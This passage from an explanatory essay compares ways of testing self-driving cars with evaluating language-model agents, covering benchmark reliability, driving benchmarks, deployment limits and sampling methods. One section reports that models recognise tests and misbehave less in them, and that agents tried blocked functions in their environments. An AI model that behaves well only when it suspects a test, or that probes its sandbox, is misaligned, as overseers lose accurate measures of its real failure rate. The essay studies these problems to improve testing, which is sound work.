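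Suppose S = 1, B = 1 and T = 20 (invented figures). A hundred tasks from one benchmark give 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.45. Infinitely many tasks from that benchmark would raise this only to 0.50, because adding tasks does not reduce B. A hundred tasks spread over ten benchmarks give 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.77.

The estimates from real data are similar. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, while adding unlimited similar tasks to any one benchmark would raise its reliability by at most about 0.10. The main limit there was the small number of scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks rank complete systems of model and scaffold very reliably (0.94 to 0.99) but models alone much less reliably (0.15 to 0.84). A team that changes the scaffold after testing therefore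 has a new system to test.

### Language models at the wheel

In *VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model drives a simulated car through city traffic and looks after a passenger, who may ask for music or a slower ride. *VehicleArena* tested nine models in closed loop on 80 tasks with one such car and 32 tasks in which language models also drove three other cars.

The researchers scored arrival, driving, passenger requests and cabin settings separately. The table shows results for two of the nine models on the 32 tasks with several such cars. Only the average speed is calculated over all 112 tasks.

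| Model | Arrived | Driving score | Cabin score | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.6% | 82.4 | 65.4 | 19.2 km/h |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 9.4% | 87.2 | 94.0 | 11.4 km/h |

GPT-5.6-Sol had the best driving and cabin scores of all nine models in these tasks and no recorded collisions in the whole benchmark, but it rarely arrived. In the 80 tasks with one such car, it again had the best cabin score but arrived in only 20.0% of them.

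GPT-5.6-Sol probably drove too slowly. An arrival counts only if the car reaches its destination before a deadline, usually set about ten seconds after the simulator's own traffic program would have finished. In the tasks with several such cars, the average route was about 200 metres and the average deadline was 50 seconds. At 11.4 km/h, a car covers 158 metres in that time. A longer deadline would presumably have raised the arrival rate, but the slowness was still a fault because, in the tasks with one such car, GPT-5.6-Sol also burdened surrounding traffic more than any other model compared, mainly through delays and missed trips.

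Written questions would not have revealed this problem. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) used a language model to generate 300,000 driving scenarios and ran them in a simulator to label the outcomes. But the 50 models it compared only answered multiple-choice questions about written descriptions of traffic. ChatGPT 4o came first with 82.5%. A model can correctly choose "brake" without deciding when to start braking or dealing with what happens next. Such questions are even further from driving than an open-loop test, in which a model at least has to plan a path.

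The format of the questions also affected the scores. Replies could be no longer than 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words, so a model that reasons in writing before it answers could run out of space. GPT-OSS-120B scored 11.5%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. Its score probably reflects the limit more than its knowledge of driving. No model appears in both studies, so they don't show whether models that answer well also drive well.

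### Nobody agrees on the operational design domain

The maker of a motorway driving system can exclude village streets from its operational design domain, but a general-purpose language-model agent has no agreed domain, because its users choose the task, the tools, the files and the language. Testers can calculate how much of their own list of tasks they have covered, but they have no agreed space of tasks to compare that list with. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* describes benchmark tasks as a convenience sample, meaning that researchers included what was easy to collect.

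An organisation that deploys an agent can set narrower limits. Kozachek and Srivastava describe how their university chose a model for an admissions assistant. Data-protection rules and a preference for European models left two candidates. Apertus-8B produced far more output, but in over half of its open-ended runs it wrote only boilerplate. The university chose Mistral-Small-2603, which wrote few files but none that contradicted the records. A general ranking by output would have placed Apertus-8B higher.

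Such limits only work if they are enforced. If staff can also ask the admissions assistant to draft contracts, its tests don't cover how people use it, just as tests on freeways did not cover the highways with crossing traffic where Tesla drivers used Autopilot. The organisation can enforce the limits by restricting the assistant's tools and file access, which is often easier than keeping a car off a particular road.

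### When the agent recognises the test

A driving system can behave differently in a simulator because the graphics or physics are wrong. A language model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Cars have changed their behavior during tests too, but only because people programmed them to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars for emissions tests. A language model can learn to recognize tests from its training text without any engineer intending it.

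Experiments in 2025 found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. In other experiments, models misbehaved less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. Models have become considerably more capable since then, so these results may understate the problem.

Running more tests does not remove this error. Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share r of real tasks, recognises a share a of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then observe a failure rate of

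(1 − a) × r.

If a model recognises 80% of its test runs as tests (a = 80%) and never fails in those, its true failure rate is five times the observed one. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure would normally put the failure rate below 0.1%, but here it could be as high as 0.5%. Nobody knows this share for a new model, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so.

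Realistic scenarios should help, but they can change behaviour for other reasons too. Kozachek and Srivastava counted how often agents tested the limits of their environment, for example by trying blocked functions. This happened 0.87 times per run in the nearly empty environment and 0.34 times in the simulated workplaces. The rate may have been lower in the workplaces because the agents had more to read there, and the study was not designed to find out whether the agents suspected a test.

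### Which selection methods carry over?

Matched pairs carry over best to agents that do not drive, since testers need only change one thing and run the task again. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) compares clean and altered versions of the same tasks, using nine agents and seven web environments. Testers could use the same method to check whether agents recognize that they are being tested, by removing an obvious clue, such as a made-up company name, and keeping the rest of the task the same.

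Hazard analysis also needs little adaptation, because an agent's tool calls are commands. For "delete this file", analysts using STPA would ask what happens if the agent deletes the only copy, deletes the file before a colleague approves, or stops halfway through deleting a folder. Covering arrays work too, once an organisation decides which factors to vary, such as the language, the number of files and the presence of other agents.

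Automated search is harder to apply to agents that do not drive. Time to collision can guide a search for car crashes because it shows how close each run came to one, but a wrong budget figure in a report often appears without any near miss in earlier runs. Counting the grading criteria an agent misses gives testers a rougher guide. Testers also need a reliable oracle, meaning a way to judge whether the agent's work is correct. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cites a review in which seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks had faults such as giving credit for incorrect work.

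The biggest gap is in exposure data, which show how often each situation arises in real use. Importance sampling depends on these data, and for language-model agents they are mostly in private logs. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 852 tasks built from real workplace sessions, but the researchers could not release them because they contain internal company information. Even those tasks would not directly show how often each situation arises, because the researchers kept only sessions they could turn into reproducible tests.

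An organisation with its own logs could draw 300 past tasks at random and run a new agent on them. If the agent made no serious mistakes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate for that kind of work, provided that it behaves the same way outside the test and staff keep giving it similar tasks.
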